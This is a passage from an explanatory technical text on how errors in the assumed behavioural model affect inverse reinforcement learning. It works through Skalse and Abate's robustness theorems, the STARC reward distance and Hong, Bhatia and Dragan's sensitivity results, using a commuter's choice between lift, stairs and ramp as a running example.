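1. Every reward that fits the data is equivalent to the true one: $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$ implies $R_1 \equiv R_2$.
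2. The model can explain all the data: $\operatorname{Im}(g) \subseteq \operatorname{Im}(f)$, where $\operatorname{Im}$ stands for the set of policies that a process can produce.
3. The model would give an equivalent reward if it were correct: $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ implies $R_1 \equiv R_2$.
4. The model is wrong: $f \neq g$.

In the first condition, $R_2$ is the true reward and $R_1$ is whatever the algorithm returns.

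The second condition concerns behaviour that the model rules out. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action some of the time, so no reward would make the commuter take the lift every morning. If she does, no reward fits her behaviour, and the result depends on the algorithm. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing actions as very rare, which would make the condition unnecessary.

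When $f$ and $g$ can produce the same set of policies, the third condition follows from the first two. It matters only if $f$ is ambiguous about policies that $g$ never produces, and Skalse and Abate include it to rule out such edge cases. Without the fourth condition, the definition would also cover a correct model, for which it would reduce to the earlier test for harmless ambiguity.

### Changing the reward first and then applying the model

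Checking the first condition directly would mean comparing every pair of rewards. Skalse and Abate prove a lemma that makes this unnecessary. If $f$ meets the third condition, it is robust to misspecification with $g$ exactly when $g \neq f$ and

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for every } R$$

for some function $t$ that turns each reward into an equivalent one, so that $t(R) \equiv R$. In other words, the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts, but for a harmlessly altered version of her reward. To find all the harmless errors, one lists the changes to the reward that the chosen standard allows and applies the model to each changed reward.

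To prove this, suppose first that $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$. By the second condition, for each reward $R$ there is a reward $t(R)$ with $f(t(R)) = g(R)$, and the first condition gives $t(R) \equiv R$. For the other direction, suppose that $g(R) = f(t(R))$ and $t(R) \equiv R$ for every $R$, and that the observer has found a reward $R_1$ with $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Then $f(R_1) = f(t(R_2))$, so the third condition gives $R_1 \equiv t(R_2)$. Since $t(R_2) \equiv R_2$, it follows that $R_1 \equiv R_2$.

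A wrong model can never recover more than the right one could. Suppose that $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$, and that two rewards lead to the same behaviour under $g$. Some reward explains that behaviour under $f$, and it must be equivalent to both of them, so they are equivalent to each other. So if two rewards differ by the chosen standard but the demonstrator would behave the same way under both, no assumption about how she behaves can distinguish them.

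The lemma also shows that a less ambiguous model is robust to more errors. If a harmless change to the reward does not affect the policy that $f$ predicts, then $f(t(R)) = f(R)$, and the change yields no new $g$. Only harmless changes that alter the policy correspond to harmless errors. A model that is exactly as ambiguous as the standard allows has no such changes, so it is not robust to any error. A less ambiguous model gives different policies for at least two equivalent rewards, and a demonstrator who swaps those two policies but otherwise follows the model would not mislead the observer. In a comment on this result, Skalse and Abate suggest that less ambiguous models are less robust, but the lemma and their own findings for the standard models indicate the opposite.

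Robustness is usually symmetric. If $f$ and $g$ can produce the same set of policies and $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$, then $g$ is robust to misspecification with $f$. Models therefore fall into families whose members can replace one another.

### Four readings of one choice

Suppose the commuter chooses every morning between the lift, the stairs and the ramp, which are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 to her, and nothing else depends on the choice. The observer uses the Boltzmann-rational model and infers the differences in value from the odds, as before.

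| How the commuter chooses | Lift | Stairs | Ramp | Assumed $\beta$ | Inferred lead of lift over stairs | Inferred lead of lift over ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 5$ | 72% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 5$ | 72% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Best option 90% of the time, the others equally often | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
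| Mostly the ramp, from habit | 20% | 10% | 70% | 5 | 0.14 | −0.25 |

In the first row, the model is correct and the observer recovers both gaps. In the second, she thinks the commuter is twice as reliable as the commuter really is, so the gaps she infers are half their true size. This error does no harm by either standard. For example, taking the stairs every day is still worth exactly as much as taking the lift on three days out of four and the ramp on the fourth.

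In the third row, the observer correctly concludes that the lift is best but wrongly concludes that the stairs and the ramp are equally good. A program choosing between those two could pick either, and picking the ramp would leave the commuter 0.6 a day worse off. In the last row, the inferred reward ranks the ramp first, although it is the worst option. A program that maximised this reward would send the commuter up the ramp every morning, leaving them 0.8 a day worse off.

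### What the Boltzmann-rational model allows

The changes to a reward that preserve the policy ordering are potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. The first two have no effect on a Boltzmann-rational policy, so by the lemma they yield no harmless errors. Scaling the reward by $c$ has the same effect on the policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$. The Boltzmann-rational model therefore recovers the policy ordering if and only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the only error is in $\beta$.

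The true $\beta$ may depend on the reward, so it doesn't matter if people with different motives choose with different amounts of care. But for any one person, $\beta$ must be the same in every state. Suppose the lift is worth 0.5 more than the stairs in the morning and 1 more in the evening, and the commuter is alert in the morning ($\beta = 5$) but tired in the evening ($\beta = 1$). An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ throughout infers gaps of 2.5 and 1. She correctly learns that the lift is better at both times, but she wrongly ranks taking it only in the morning above taking it only in the evening.

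Recovering only the optimal policies is much easier. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational model does this if and only if the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and, in each state,

$$\arg\max_{a} \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_{a} Q^*(s,a)$$

so that her most frequent actions are exactly the best ones. The reason is that the model turns a higher frequency into a higher inferred Q-value. Whatever reward the algorithm returns, its optimal actions in each state are the ones that the demonstrator takes most often there.

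The third commuter in the table meets this condition although her choices don't follow the Boltzmann formula. An observer who assumed that people pick the best option 90% of the time and choose equally among the others otherwise couldn't have explained a Boltzmann-rational commuter, because that model never produces the frequencies 72%, 26.5% and 1.3%. The Boltzmann-rational model is the safer assumption because, for any policy that takes every action sometimes, there is a reward that explains it under that model.

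The condition also shows that this kind of success requires little of the inferred reward. If the environment stays the same, someone who wants only an optimal policy could skip inferring a reward and copy the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state.

Skalse and Abate also argue that it is no coincidence that scale is the one harmless error when the goal is the policy ordering. Suppose that a model's policy changes continuously with the reward, and that multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the policy. Shrinking any reward towards zero would then leave the policy unchanged, so by continuity every reward would lead to the same policy as the zero reward, and behaviour would reveal nothing about the reward. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to scale for some rewards. It could ignore scale except for rewards very close to zero, but Skalse and Abate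 consider this unnatural.

Counting dimensions leads to a similar conclusion. With three options and one state, a policy contains two independent numbers, which correspond to the two gaps in value between the options. When one option is best and another worst, the policy ordering determines the order of the options and the relative size of the gaps, but not their absolute size. A continuous model that recovers the ordering and can explain every policy with no zero probabilities therefore has one more number than the ordering requires, and an error in that number doesn't change the ordering.

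### The maximum causal entropy and optimality models

The same argument works for the maximum causal entropy model. Multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the weight $\alpha$ of the randomness bonus by $c$. The model therefore recovers the policy ordering if and only if the demonstrator follows the model with some value of $\alpha$, which again may depend on the reward.

Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors under which the maximum causal entropy model still recovers the optimal policies. The lemma requires the observed policy to be the maximum causal entropy policy for some reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, but this condition is hard to restate in terms of behaviour. With only one state, the model is identical to the Boltzmann-rational model and tolerates the same errors. With more states, it can fail to recover the optimal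 policies even if the demonstrator takes the best action most often.

In the earlier example with two doors, suppose the first door leads to a room where one action gives 0.9 and the other gives 0, and the second door leads to a room where both actions give 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second door is better by 0.09, and a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ chooses it 52% of the time. An observer who assumes the maximum causal entropy model with $\alpha = 1$ would expect 60%, because of the bonus for randomness in the second room. Since she sees only 52%, she infers that the first door is better by 0.23.

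The opposite mistake is also possible. If the good action in the first room gives a reward of 1.1, the first door is better by 0.09, but a maximum causal entropy agent still chooses the second door 57% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model then concludes that the second door is better. Both models describe a noisy optimiser, and it can be hard to say which describes people better, but using one in place of the other can reverse the observer's conclusion about which option has the higher value.

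The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. Skalse and Abate treat its data as the set of actions that the demonstrator takes in each state, ignoring how often she takes each one. Two rewards then give the same data exactly when they have the same optimal policies. This makes the model as ambiguous as the weaker standard allows, so by the lemma it is not robust under that standard. Under the stronger standard, it fails the third condition even when it is correct, except with one state and two actions. In that case the two standards coincide, so the model is again not robust to any misspecification.

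All four rows of the table would look the same to an observer who used this model. The commuter sometimes takes the lift, sometimes the stairs and sometimes the ramp, so the observer would conclude that all three are optimal. If she dismissed the rarer choices as mistakes, she would be using a different behavioural model, in which the most frequent action is the best one.

In a summary of their work, Skalse and Abate rank the Boltzmann-rational model as the most robust of the three, followed by the maximum causal entropy model and then the optimality model.

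None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition dynamics. For the discount factor, this follows from two earlier results. A model that assumes $\gamma_1$ and is unaffected by potential shaping meets the third condition only if the rewards are judged at $\gamma_1$. If the demonstrator uses a different factor $\gamma_2$, the correct model meets it only at $\gamma_2$. A wrong model can't recover more than the correct one, so robustness would require judging the rewards at both factors at once, which is impossible. The argument for the transition dynamics is the same, with successor redistribution in place of shaping. As before, the result for the discount factor excludes environments where actions don't affect the next state.

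### Habits and impulses

The most frequent action determines which policy comes out as optimal, so a habit does harm when it is strong enough to change that action. Suppose the commuter takes the ramp without thinking on some fraction of mornings and otherwise chooses as in the first row of the table. The lift remains her most frequent choice until habit accounts for about 41% of mornings. Slips that are equally likely to produce any option, such as pressing a random button while distracted, never change which option is most frequent, as long as she sometimes makes a real choice.

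The policy ordering is much more fragile. If the commuter acts out of habit on only 10% of mornings, they take the ramp 11% of the time, and the observer infers that the ramp is 0.35 worse than the lift instead of 0.8. The inferred reward still puts the three options in the right order, but it ranks taking the lift on 70% of days and the ramp on 30% above always taking the stairs, even though the stairs would be better for the commuter.

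A habit can also be harmless when it agrees with the person's preferences. Someone who takes the lift automatically, and would choose it on reflection, looks more reliable than she is. The observer can't tell this case from the harmful one by watching, because each commuter takes one option most of the time. The observer needs some other reason to believe that the most frequent action is the best, such as knowing that the commuter formed the habit by trying all three options.

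Impulses are also a difficulty because they tend to arise in particular situations, and the condition on the most frequent action has to hold in every state, including those where temptation is strongest. The naïve agent in the gym example usually buys the membership but then usually goes home. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the agent should buy the membership but not exercise, although the best plan at that discount factor is to do both.

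The sophisticated agent foresees her later behaviour and mostly declines the membership, because she doesn't trust herself to use it. Her choice is sensible given what she will do later, but $Q^*$ assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on, so it ranks joining above declining. The observer therefore gets this agent wrong too, and concludes that she doesn't want the membership.

### Whether exact equivalence asks too much

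One can object that the definition counts trivial errors as failures. Suppose the lift and the stairs are equally good, and the commuter takes the lift 50% of the time, the stairs 45% and the ramp 5%. The observer infers that only the lift is optimal. Under the true reward the stairs are optimal too, so the two rewards aren't equivalent, but a program that always chose the lift would still act optimally.

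The definition also requires the inference to succeed for every possible true reward. Suppose the commuter can choose only the lift or the ramp, and takes the ramp from habit on 5% of mornings. For some rewards, the habit reverses the conclusion about which option is better, so the Boltzmann-rational model fails the test. With $\beta = 5$, however, this happens only when the lift is better by less than about 0.02, so acting on the wrong conclusion loses at most about 0.02 of reward a day. The model would also fail if habit accounted for 60% of mornings, but the ramp would then be her most frequent choice however much better the lift was.

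Knowing more about the reward can make the test easier to pass. Suppose the observer knows that every option is either good or bad, with all good options equally good and all bad ones equally bad. The commuter who takes the best option 90% of the time then behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational one with some $\beta$, and the observer recovers the whole policy ordering. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when the reward must come from a smaller class, a model that was robust to some error stays robust to it, unless the error no longer affects behaviour at all. If the model met the third condition for all rewards, the only errors it newly tolerates are those that match, within the class, errors it already tolerated.

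In another respect the standards are too weak. The earlier theorems on transfer show that rewards equivalent in the original environment may stop being equivalent if the dynamics or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate suggest choosing the standard based on how the reward will be used.

Skalse and Abate acknowledged in 2023 that requiring exact agreement is demanding. They wrote that if the assumed discount factor and dynamics are nearly right, the learned reward will presumably lead to similar optimal policies and a similar ordering of policies, but they left the question to later work. Equivalence can't settle it, because two rewards are either equivalent or not. In their 2024 paper, they therefore use the STARC distance instead to study how far apart the learned and true rewards can be.

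## How large the error can be in the worst case

The equivalence test doesn't distinguish between a habit of taking the ramp on 10% of mornings and one of taking it on 60%. Comparing their effects requires a measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one, and Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance. They prove that a small error in the behavioural model, whether in the policy, the discount factor or the transition dynamics, does not guarantee a small error in the reward. But their proofs rely on particular kinds of reward, which an observer may sometimes have good reason to rule out.

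### Why plain numerical distance misleads

The simplest way to compare two reward functions is to write each as a list of numbers and take the Euclidean distance between the lists. Suppose one reward function gives 0.01 for the lift and another gives −0.01, while both give 0 for the stairs. The distance between them is only 0.02, but they rank policies in opposite orders. A third reward function that gives 1,000 for the lift and 0 for the stairs is almost 1,000 away from the first, although the two rank all policies the same way.

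The problem arises in every environment. If a reward $R$ makes some policies better than others, then $cR$ and $-cR$ rank policies in opposite orders for every positive $c$, and the distance between them approaches zero as $c$ does.

### Building the STARC distance

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced STARC ("standardised reward comparison") as a family of distances, and Skalse and Abate use one standard version. This version removes every difference between two rewards that doesn't affect the policy ordering, then measures what remains. The commuter's true daily rewards are 3 for the lift, 2 for the stairs and 0 for the ramp, and the learned rewards from the earlier example are 3, 0 and 2.

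The calculation first removes potential shaping and successor redistribution by replacing $R$ with $c(R)$, the reward with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that differ from $R$ only by these two changes. The commuter faces the same choice every day, so shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, and subtracting their average removes it. The true reward becomes 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3.

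Dividing by the length of $c(R)$ then removes positive scaling. The commuter's true reward has length 2.16 at this point, so it becomes 0.62, 0.15 and −0.77. A reward under which all policies tie has length zero and stays at zero. If $s(R)$ is the result, the STARC distance is half the remaining Euclidean distance:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert$$

The learned reward becomes 0.62, −0.77 and 0.15. It differs from the true one by 0.93 for both the stairs and the ramp, which gives a Euclidean distance of 1.31 and a STARC distance of 0.65.

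If neither reward gives all policies the same expected return, the distance between the two rewards is $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them after standardisation. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a distance of 1 means that the standardised rewards are exact opposites. A right angle gives a distance of 0.71 by Skalse and Abate's definition, although they describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. A reward that gives all policies the same expected return is at a distance of 0.5 from any reward that doesn't.

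The table compares several learned rewards with the true rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The last column gives the most true reward the commuter could lose if a program replaced one policy with another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. It expresses this loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

| Learned reward for lift, stairs, ramp | Angle | STARC distance | Largest loss |
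|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 14, 10 | 0° | 0 | 0% |
| 3, 1, 0 | 22° | 0.19 | 33% |
| 3, 0, 1 | 60° | 0.50 | 78% |
| 1, 3, 0 | 60° | 0.50 | 78% |
| 3, 0, 2 | 82° | 0.65 | 89% |
| 0, 1, 3 | 180° | 1 | 100% |

The learned reward of 3, 1 and 0 puts the options in the right order, but under it, always taking the stairs is no better than taking the lift one day in three and the ramp otherwise. The stairs are truly worth 2 a day and the mixture only 1, so switching from the stairs to the mixture loses a third of the range. The two rewards at a distance of 0.5 have the same largest loss, although one correctly ranks the lift first and the other ranks the stairs first. The STARC distance depends on how a reward orders all policies, so it can be large even when the reward ranks the best policy first.

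### Why the distance is essentially unique

In the table, the largest loss is always between 1 and 1.8 times the distance. Skalse and Abate prove that such limits exist in every finite environment. For the upper limit, there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the learned reward $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

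The left-hand side is the regret, measured by the true reward $R_1$, of switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. For the lower limit, there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies meets the same condition and has

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

The worst-case regret, relative to the range of the true reward, is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The constants depend on the transition dynamics and the discount factor, so a distance of 0.1 can correspond to different amounts of regret in different environments.

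The geometry of occupancy measures explains both bounds. Switching policies changes the occupancy measure, and the resulting change in value is the inner product of that change and the reward. If two rewards point in nearly the same direction, a switch that doesn't lower the value under one can lower it only slightly under the other. If they point in clearly different directions, some available switch raises the value under one and lowers it under the other.

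Any other distance with both bounds is within a constant factor of the STARC distance. Using it instead could change the numbers in the theorems, but it couldn't give a guarantee where the error, measured by the STARC distance, can stay large however small the mistake is. A measure that avoided these results would have to give something weaker than a bound on worst-case regret.

Two earlier distances had similar aims. In 2021, Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, the Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison, which doesn't depend on the transition dynamics and gives an upper bound on regret. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, which uses some information about the dynamics but for which they proved no such bound. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain that EPIC doesn't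 suit their question because successor redistribution alone can turn any reward into two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. Redistribution doesn't affect behaviour under the three standard models, so even a correct model couldn't guarantee a small error as measured by EPIC. EPIC treats these rewards as different because they can favour different policies once the dynamics change, but the STARC distance is the better guide to losses in the original environment.

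### Robustness up to an error of epsilon

Let $f$ again be the observer's model and $g$ the process that produces the behaviour. The model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if it meets the earlier four conditions, with a distance of at most $\epsilon$ in place of equivalence. The first condition now says that if $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2) \le \epsilon$. The third, which concerns a correct model, now says that if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2) \le \epsilon$. The other two conditions are unchanged.

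With the STARC distance and $\epsilon = 0$, this is the earlier test for recovering the policy ordering.

The lemma about changing the reward first also holds for the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. Each model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ exactly when $g \neq f$ and a demonstrator who follows $g$ behaves as $f$ predicts for an altered reward $t(R)$ that is always within $\epsilon$ of her true reward $R$. Skalse and Abate also show which alterations qualify when $\epsilon$ is below 0.5. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling are allowed without limit, and any further change may move the reward by at most $\sin(2\arcsin\epsilon)$ times the length of $c(R)$, which is about 20% of that length for $\epsilon = 0.1$. They concede that the condition is hard to interpret, because it describes altered rewards rather than recognisable features of a person's behaviour.

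The commuter described earlier, who has a habit on 10% of mornings, behaves in a way that makes the ramp look only 0.35 worse than the lift instead of 0.8. The STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0.18, and the largest possible loss is 32% of the range.

The definition, however, requires the error to be small for every true reward. Another commuter has the same habit but hardly cares how she gets upstairs. The lift and the stairs are each worth 0.01 to her, and the ramp is worth 0. She takes the ramp on 39% of mornings and the lift and the stairs on about 30% each. The observer infers that the ramp is the best option and that the other two are equally bad, the exact opposite of the truth. The distance is 1, so the Boltzmann-rational model isn't $\epsilon$-robust to this habit for any $\epsilon$ below 1.

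Even a correct optimality model fails unless the observer accepts a large $\epsilon$. If the commuter always takes the lift, her rewards could be close to 3, 3 and 0 or close to 3, 0 and 3, with the lift slightly ahead in both cases. These two reward functions are almost 0.87 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except those with one state and two actions, has a threshold for $\epsilon$ below which the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification.

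### Small changes in the policy

A habit on 10% of mornings changes the probability of each action by at most ten percentage points. Many other departures from a behavioural model also change the policy only slightly, and so does estimating the policy from a limited number of observations. Skalse and Abate therefore ask when a model tolerates every change of at most a given size $\delta$. Their answer is that a model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to all such changes if and only if distant rewards always yield distant policies:

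$$d(R_1,R_2) > \epsilon \ \Longrightarrow\ d^{\Pi}\bigl(f(R_1),f(R_2)\bigr) > \delta$$

Here $d^{\Pi}$ is the chosen distance between policies, such as Euclidean distance. The result covers only changes that produce a policy the model can explain.

To show that the condition is sufficient, suppose that the true reward is $R_2$ and the observer infers a reward $R_1$ for which $f(R_1)$ is the observed policy. That policy is within $\delta$ of $f(R_2)$, the policy the model predicts for the true reward, so the condition implies that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are within $\epsilon$ of each other. To show that the condition is necessary, suppose that two rewards are more than $\epsilon$ apart but lead to policies within $\delta$ of each other. A demonstrator who follows the model except that she swaps these two policies is never more than $\delta$ from the model's prediction. Yet if she has one of the two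 rewards, the observer infers the other, which is an error of more than $\epsilon$.

No continuous model meets the condition for any $\epsilon$ below 1, however small $\delta$ is. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous, meaning that a small enough numerical change in the reward makes only a small change in the policy. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close, so a continuous model gives them similar policies, even though the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1.

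Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the lift is worth 0.01 more to the commuter than the stairs. She takes the lift on 50.25% of mornings. If the stairs were worth 0.01 more, she would take the lift on 49.75% of mornings, which is only half a percentage point lower. A habit of taking the stairs on 1% of mornings would also lower her share of lift rides from 50.25% to 49.75%, so she would behave like someone with the opposite reward. Sampling error can also make her seem to prefer the stairs, because the difference between 50.25% and an even split reaches two standard errors only after about 160,000 mornings.

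### Rewards near zero

The obvious objection is that this commuter barely cares about the outcome. If the observer gets her preference backwards, she loses 0.01 a morning, which counts as a total failure only because the loss is divided by the range of her reward. Skalse and Abate accept that the example isn't very worrying by itself, because people are unlikely to have such rewards and algorithms are unlikely to return them. A natural remedy would be to consider only rewards above some minimum size.

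Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards to have a minimum Euclidean length doesn't prevent large errors. Their theorem still applies if the observer considers all rewards of one fixed length and no others, however large that length is. The proof starts with a tiny reward and its negative, which lead to nearly identical policies but rank policies in opposite orders. It then adds the same large potential shaping to both, which makes them long without changing the policies they lead to or how they rank policies.

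In the three-state environment with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose action $a$ gives a reward of 4.99, action $b$ gives −4, and $y$ gives 10. The value of $b$ is $-4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 5$, so $b$ is better by 0.01. If $a$ gave 5.01 instead, $b$ would be worse by 0.01. None of these rewards looks small, but a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ chooses $b$ 50.25% of the time in the first case and 49.75% in the second.

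Padding the rewards gets around a minimum size only if the observer measures size before removing shaping. The agent receives large rewards whatever it does, and only 0.01 of that reward depends on its choice. A minimum on the length of $c(R)$, which leaves out shaping and redistribution, would exclude both padded rewards, and the proof would fail. For example, when $\beta = 1$, a commuter choosing between two options whose values differ by at least 0.2 takes the better one at least 55% of the time. An error of less than five percentage points then cannot make the worse option look better.

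Very large rewards can also cause trouble when there are three or more options. Suppose the lift, the stairs and the ramp are worth 20, 10 and 0 to one person and 20, 0 and 10 to another. With $\beta = 1$, both take the lift on more than 99.99% of mornings. Their policies differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but their rewards are 0.5 apart. An observer could easily confuse them and then not know which one to send up the stairs if the lift broke down.

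The problem disappears if the length of $c(R)$ must lie between a positive minimum and some maximum. The Boltzmann-rational model gives different policies to any two rewards that still differ once shaping and redistribution are removed. On a closed and bounded set, a continuous function with this property can't map distant rewards to arbitrarily close policies, so for every $\epsilon$ some positive $\delta$ is safe. The same argument works for the maximum causal entropy model.

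The observer has to justify these limits from outside knowledge. The observer can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the reward from choices, so the minimum is an assumption about that product. With $\beta = 0.01$, a commuter who values the lift one unit more than the stairs also takes it only 50.25% of the time.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics

An error in $\beta$ is harmless at every $\epsilon$, because it only rescales the inferred reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the model isn't $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The same is true if the assumed transition dynamics differ from the real ones for even one action in one state. The discount factor is hard to know, and Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

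Both theorems cover the same models and environments as the earlier transfer results, including all three standard models. They follow from those results and a short lemma: if $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$, then any two true rewards that produce the same behaviour under $g$ are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Robustness implies that some reward $R_3$ produces this behaviour under $f$ and that both true rewards are within $\epsilon$ of $R_3$, so the bound follows from the triangle inequality.

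The factor of two means that a wrong model can have a smaller worst-case error than the right one, whereas under the equivalence test it could never recover more than the right one. Suppose the right model can't distinguish two rewards that are $2\epsilon$ apart. It may return either one when the other is true, which is an error of $2\epsilon$. A wrong model that always returns a reward halfway between them has an error of only $\epsilon$.

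Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor $\gamma_1$, the demonstrator uses a different discount factor $\gamma_2$, and we measure the error using $\gamma_3$. Then $\gamma_3$ must differ from at least one of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

If $\gamma_3$ differs from the demonstrator's discount factor $\gamma_2$, the earlier transfer result gives two rewards that produce the same behaviour at $\gamma_2$ but are opposites at $\gamma_3$. Their distance is 1, so by the lemma $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.5. If $\gamma_3$ differs from the observer's factor, each policy is compatible under her model with rewards up to 1 apart at $\gamma_3$, which violates the third condition for every $\epsilon$ below 1. Some of these rewards are also at least 0.5 from the true one, since no reward can be less than 0.5 from both of two opposites. The proof for the dynamics is the same, with redistribution in place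 of shaping.

An example reaches the limit of 0.5 exactly. In the three-state environment, suppose $a$ gives 8.9, $b$ gives 0 and $y$ gives 10. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.89 is indifferent, because $0.89 \times 10 = 8.9$, and takes each action half the time. She would behave the same way if the rewards were −8.9, 0 and −10. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 infers from the even split that all policies are equally good. With a factor of 0.9, however, $b$ is better than $a$ by 0.1 under the positive rewards and worse by 0.1 under the negative ones. The inferred reward is at a distance of 0.5 from both reward functions.

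A minimum on the stakes doesn't help the observer here. If the rewards were 8,900 and 10,000, the demonstrator would still be indifferent at 0.89, but 100 units would depend on the choice at 0.9. A maximum reward size helps by limiting the absolute error. If the reward in $y$ must lie between −10 and 10, the observer's estimate of the gap between $a$ and $b$ is wrong by at most 0.1, whether we judge it at 0.89 or at 0.9, so she ranks the two actions correctly whenever the true gap is larger than that. The STARC distance can still be large for smaller gaps, because it measures the error relative to the stakes.

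### Algorithms that return simple rewards

Skalse and Abate conclude that their results pose a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every true reward and every reward that fits the data. In practice, though, an algorithm returns one reward, and it may well be biased towards small or simple ones.

Such a preference helps when we judge the result at the demonstrator's own discount factor. In the original three-state example, $a$ gives 1, $b$ gives 0 and $y$ gives 2. If the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.89, her choices reveal that $b$ is better by 0.78. Suppose an observer assumes a factor of 0.9, fixes the reward in $x$ at 0, and looks for the reward with the smallest Euclidean length. The observer finds about −0.28 for $a$, 0.28 for $b$ and 0.25 for $y$. At the demonstrator's factor of 0.89, this reward makes $b$ better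 by 0.778, very close to the true 0.78. The rewards that reverse the choice contain large entries that nearly cancel, so this algorithm would never select them.

The same rule works well for a small mistake about the dynamics. Suppose a lift ride is worth 1 to the commuter whether or not the lift breaks down. The lift breaks down on 2% of mornings, but the observer believes it breaks down on 1%. The smallest reward that averages 1 at the assumed rate is about 1.01 for a normal ride and 0.01 for a breakdown. At the real rate it averages 0.99, so the observer is wrong by 1%.

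But a tie-breaking rule does not affect the true reward. In the example with rewards of 8.9 and 10, the demonstrator's even split doesn't show which action is better at a discount factor of 0.9, so every algorithm has to guess. An observer has the same problem when she plans for someone using a higher discount factor than that person's own. She could tell which action is better only with other information, such as whether $y$ is pleasant or unpleasant.

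The observer can include such information through a class of likely rewards. Skalse and Abate note that the probabilistic guarantee described earlier for such classes also applies to $\epsilon$-robustness. The class has to exclude the bad pairs without excluding the person's actual reward, and limiting it to simple rewards may not achieve this. For example, someone who enjoys normal lift rides but dreads getting stuck has a simple reward with one large negative entry, and a small error in the breakdown rate matters far more for her than for someone who is indifferent to breakdowns.

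## When small modelling errors cause only small reward errors

The worst-case theorems allow almost any reward function, but an observer often knows more. She may know which features of a journey matter to a driver, and only need to find out how much each one matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this case. The reward function has a known form with unknown parameters $\theta$, and the observer picks the parameters under which her behavioural model makes the observed actions most likely. They prove one unfavourable and one favourable theorem, and argue that the favourable one is a better guide to practice.

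Let $f_\theta$ be the policy that the observer's model predicts for parameters $\theta$, and $g_\theta$ the policy that a demonstrator with those parameters in fact follows. The true parameters are $\theta^*$, the inferred ones are $\hat\theta$, and the reward error is the squared Euclidean distance between them. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

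$$D(g \,\|\, f) = \sum_a g(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{g(a \mid s)}{f(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it becomes very large if the demonstrator often takes an action that the model considers almost impossible. Suppose the stairs are worth 0.8 more to the commuter than the lift, so that with $\beta = 1$ the model predicts the stairs on 69% of mornings. If she takes the lift from habit on 10% of mornings, she uses the stairs on 62% of mornings, and the divergence is 0.011.

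### A small bias in the worst possible place

The unfavourable theorem uses the strictest version of this measure, the largest divergence over all states and all parameters. It covers any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of observed actions. However small a divergence we allow, there is a demonstrator within that limit for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, yet the observer's estimate is wrong by at least half the width of the parameter range. Hong and colleagues state a larger error, with a squared distance more than half the largest possible. That can't hold in general, because an estimate in the middle of an interval is never further than half the interval's width from the true value.

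To construct this demonstrator, they choose true parameters far from the ones the observer will infer. The demonstrator's policy matches the observer's model, except that at the true parameters it has a narrow spike of extra probability around each observed action. The spikes are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence. Someone who knew about the spikes would infer the true parameters, but the observer's model omits them, so she infers parameters far from the true ones.

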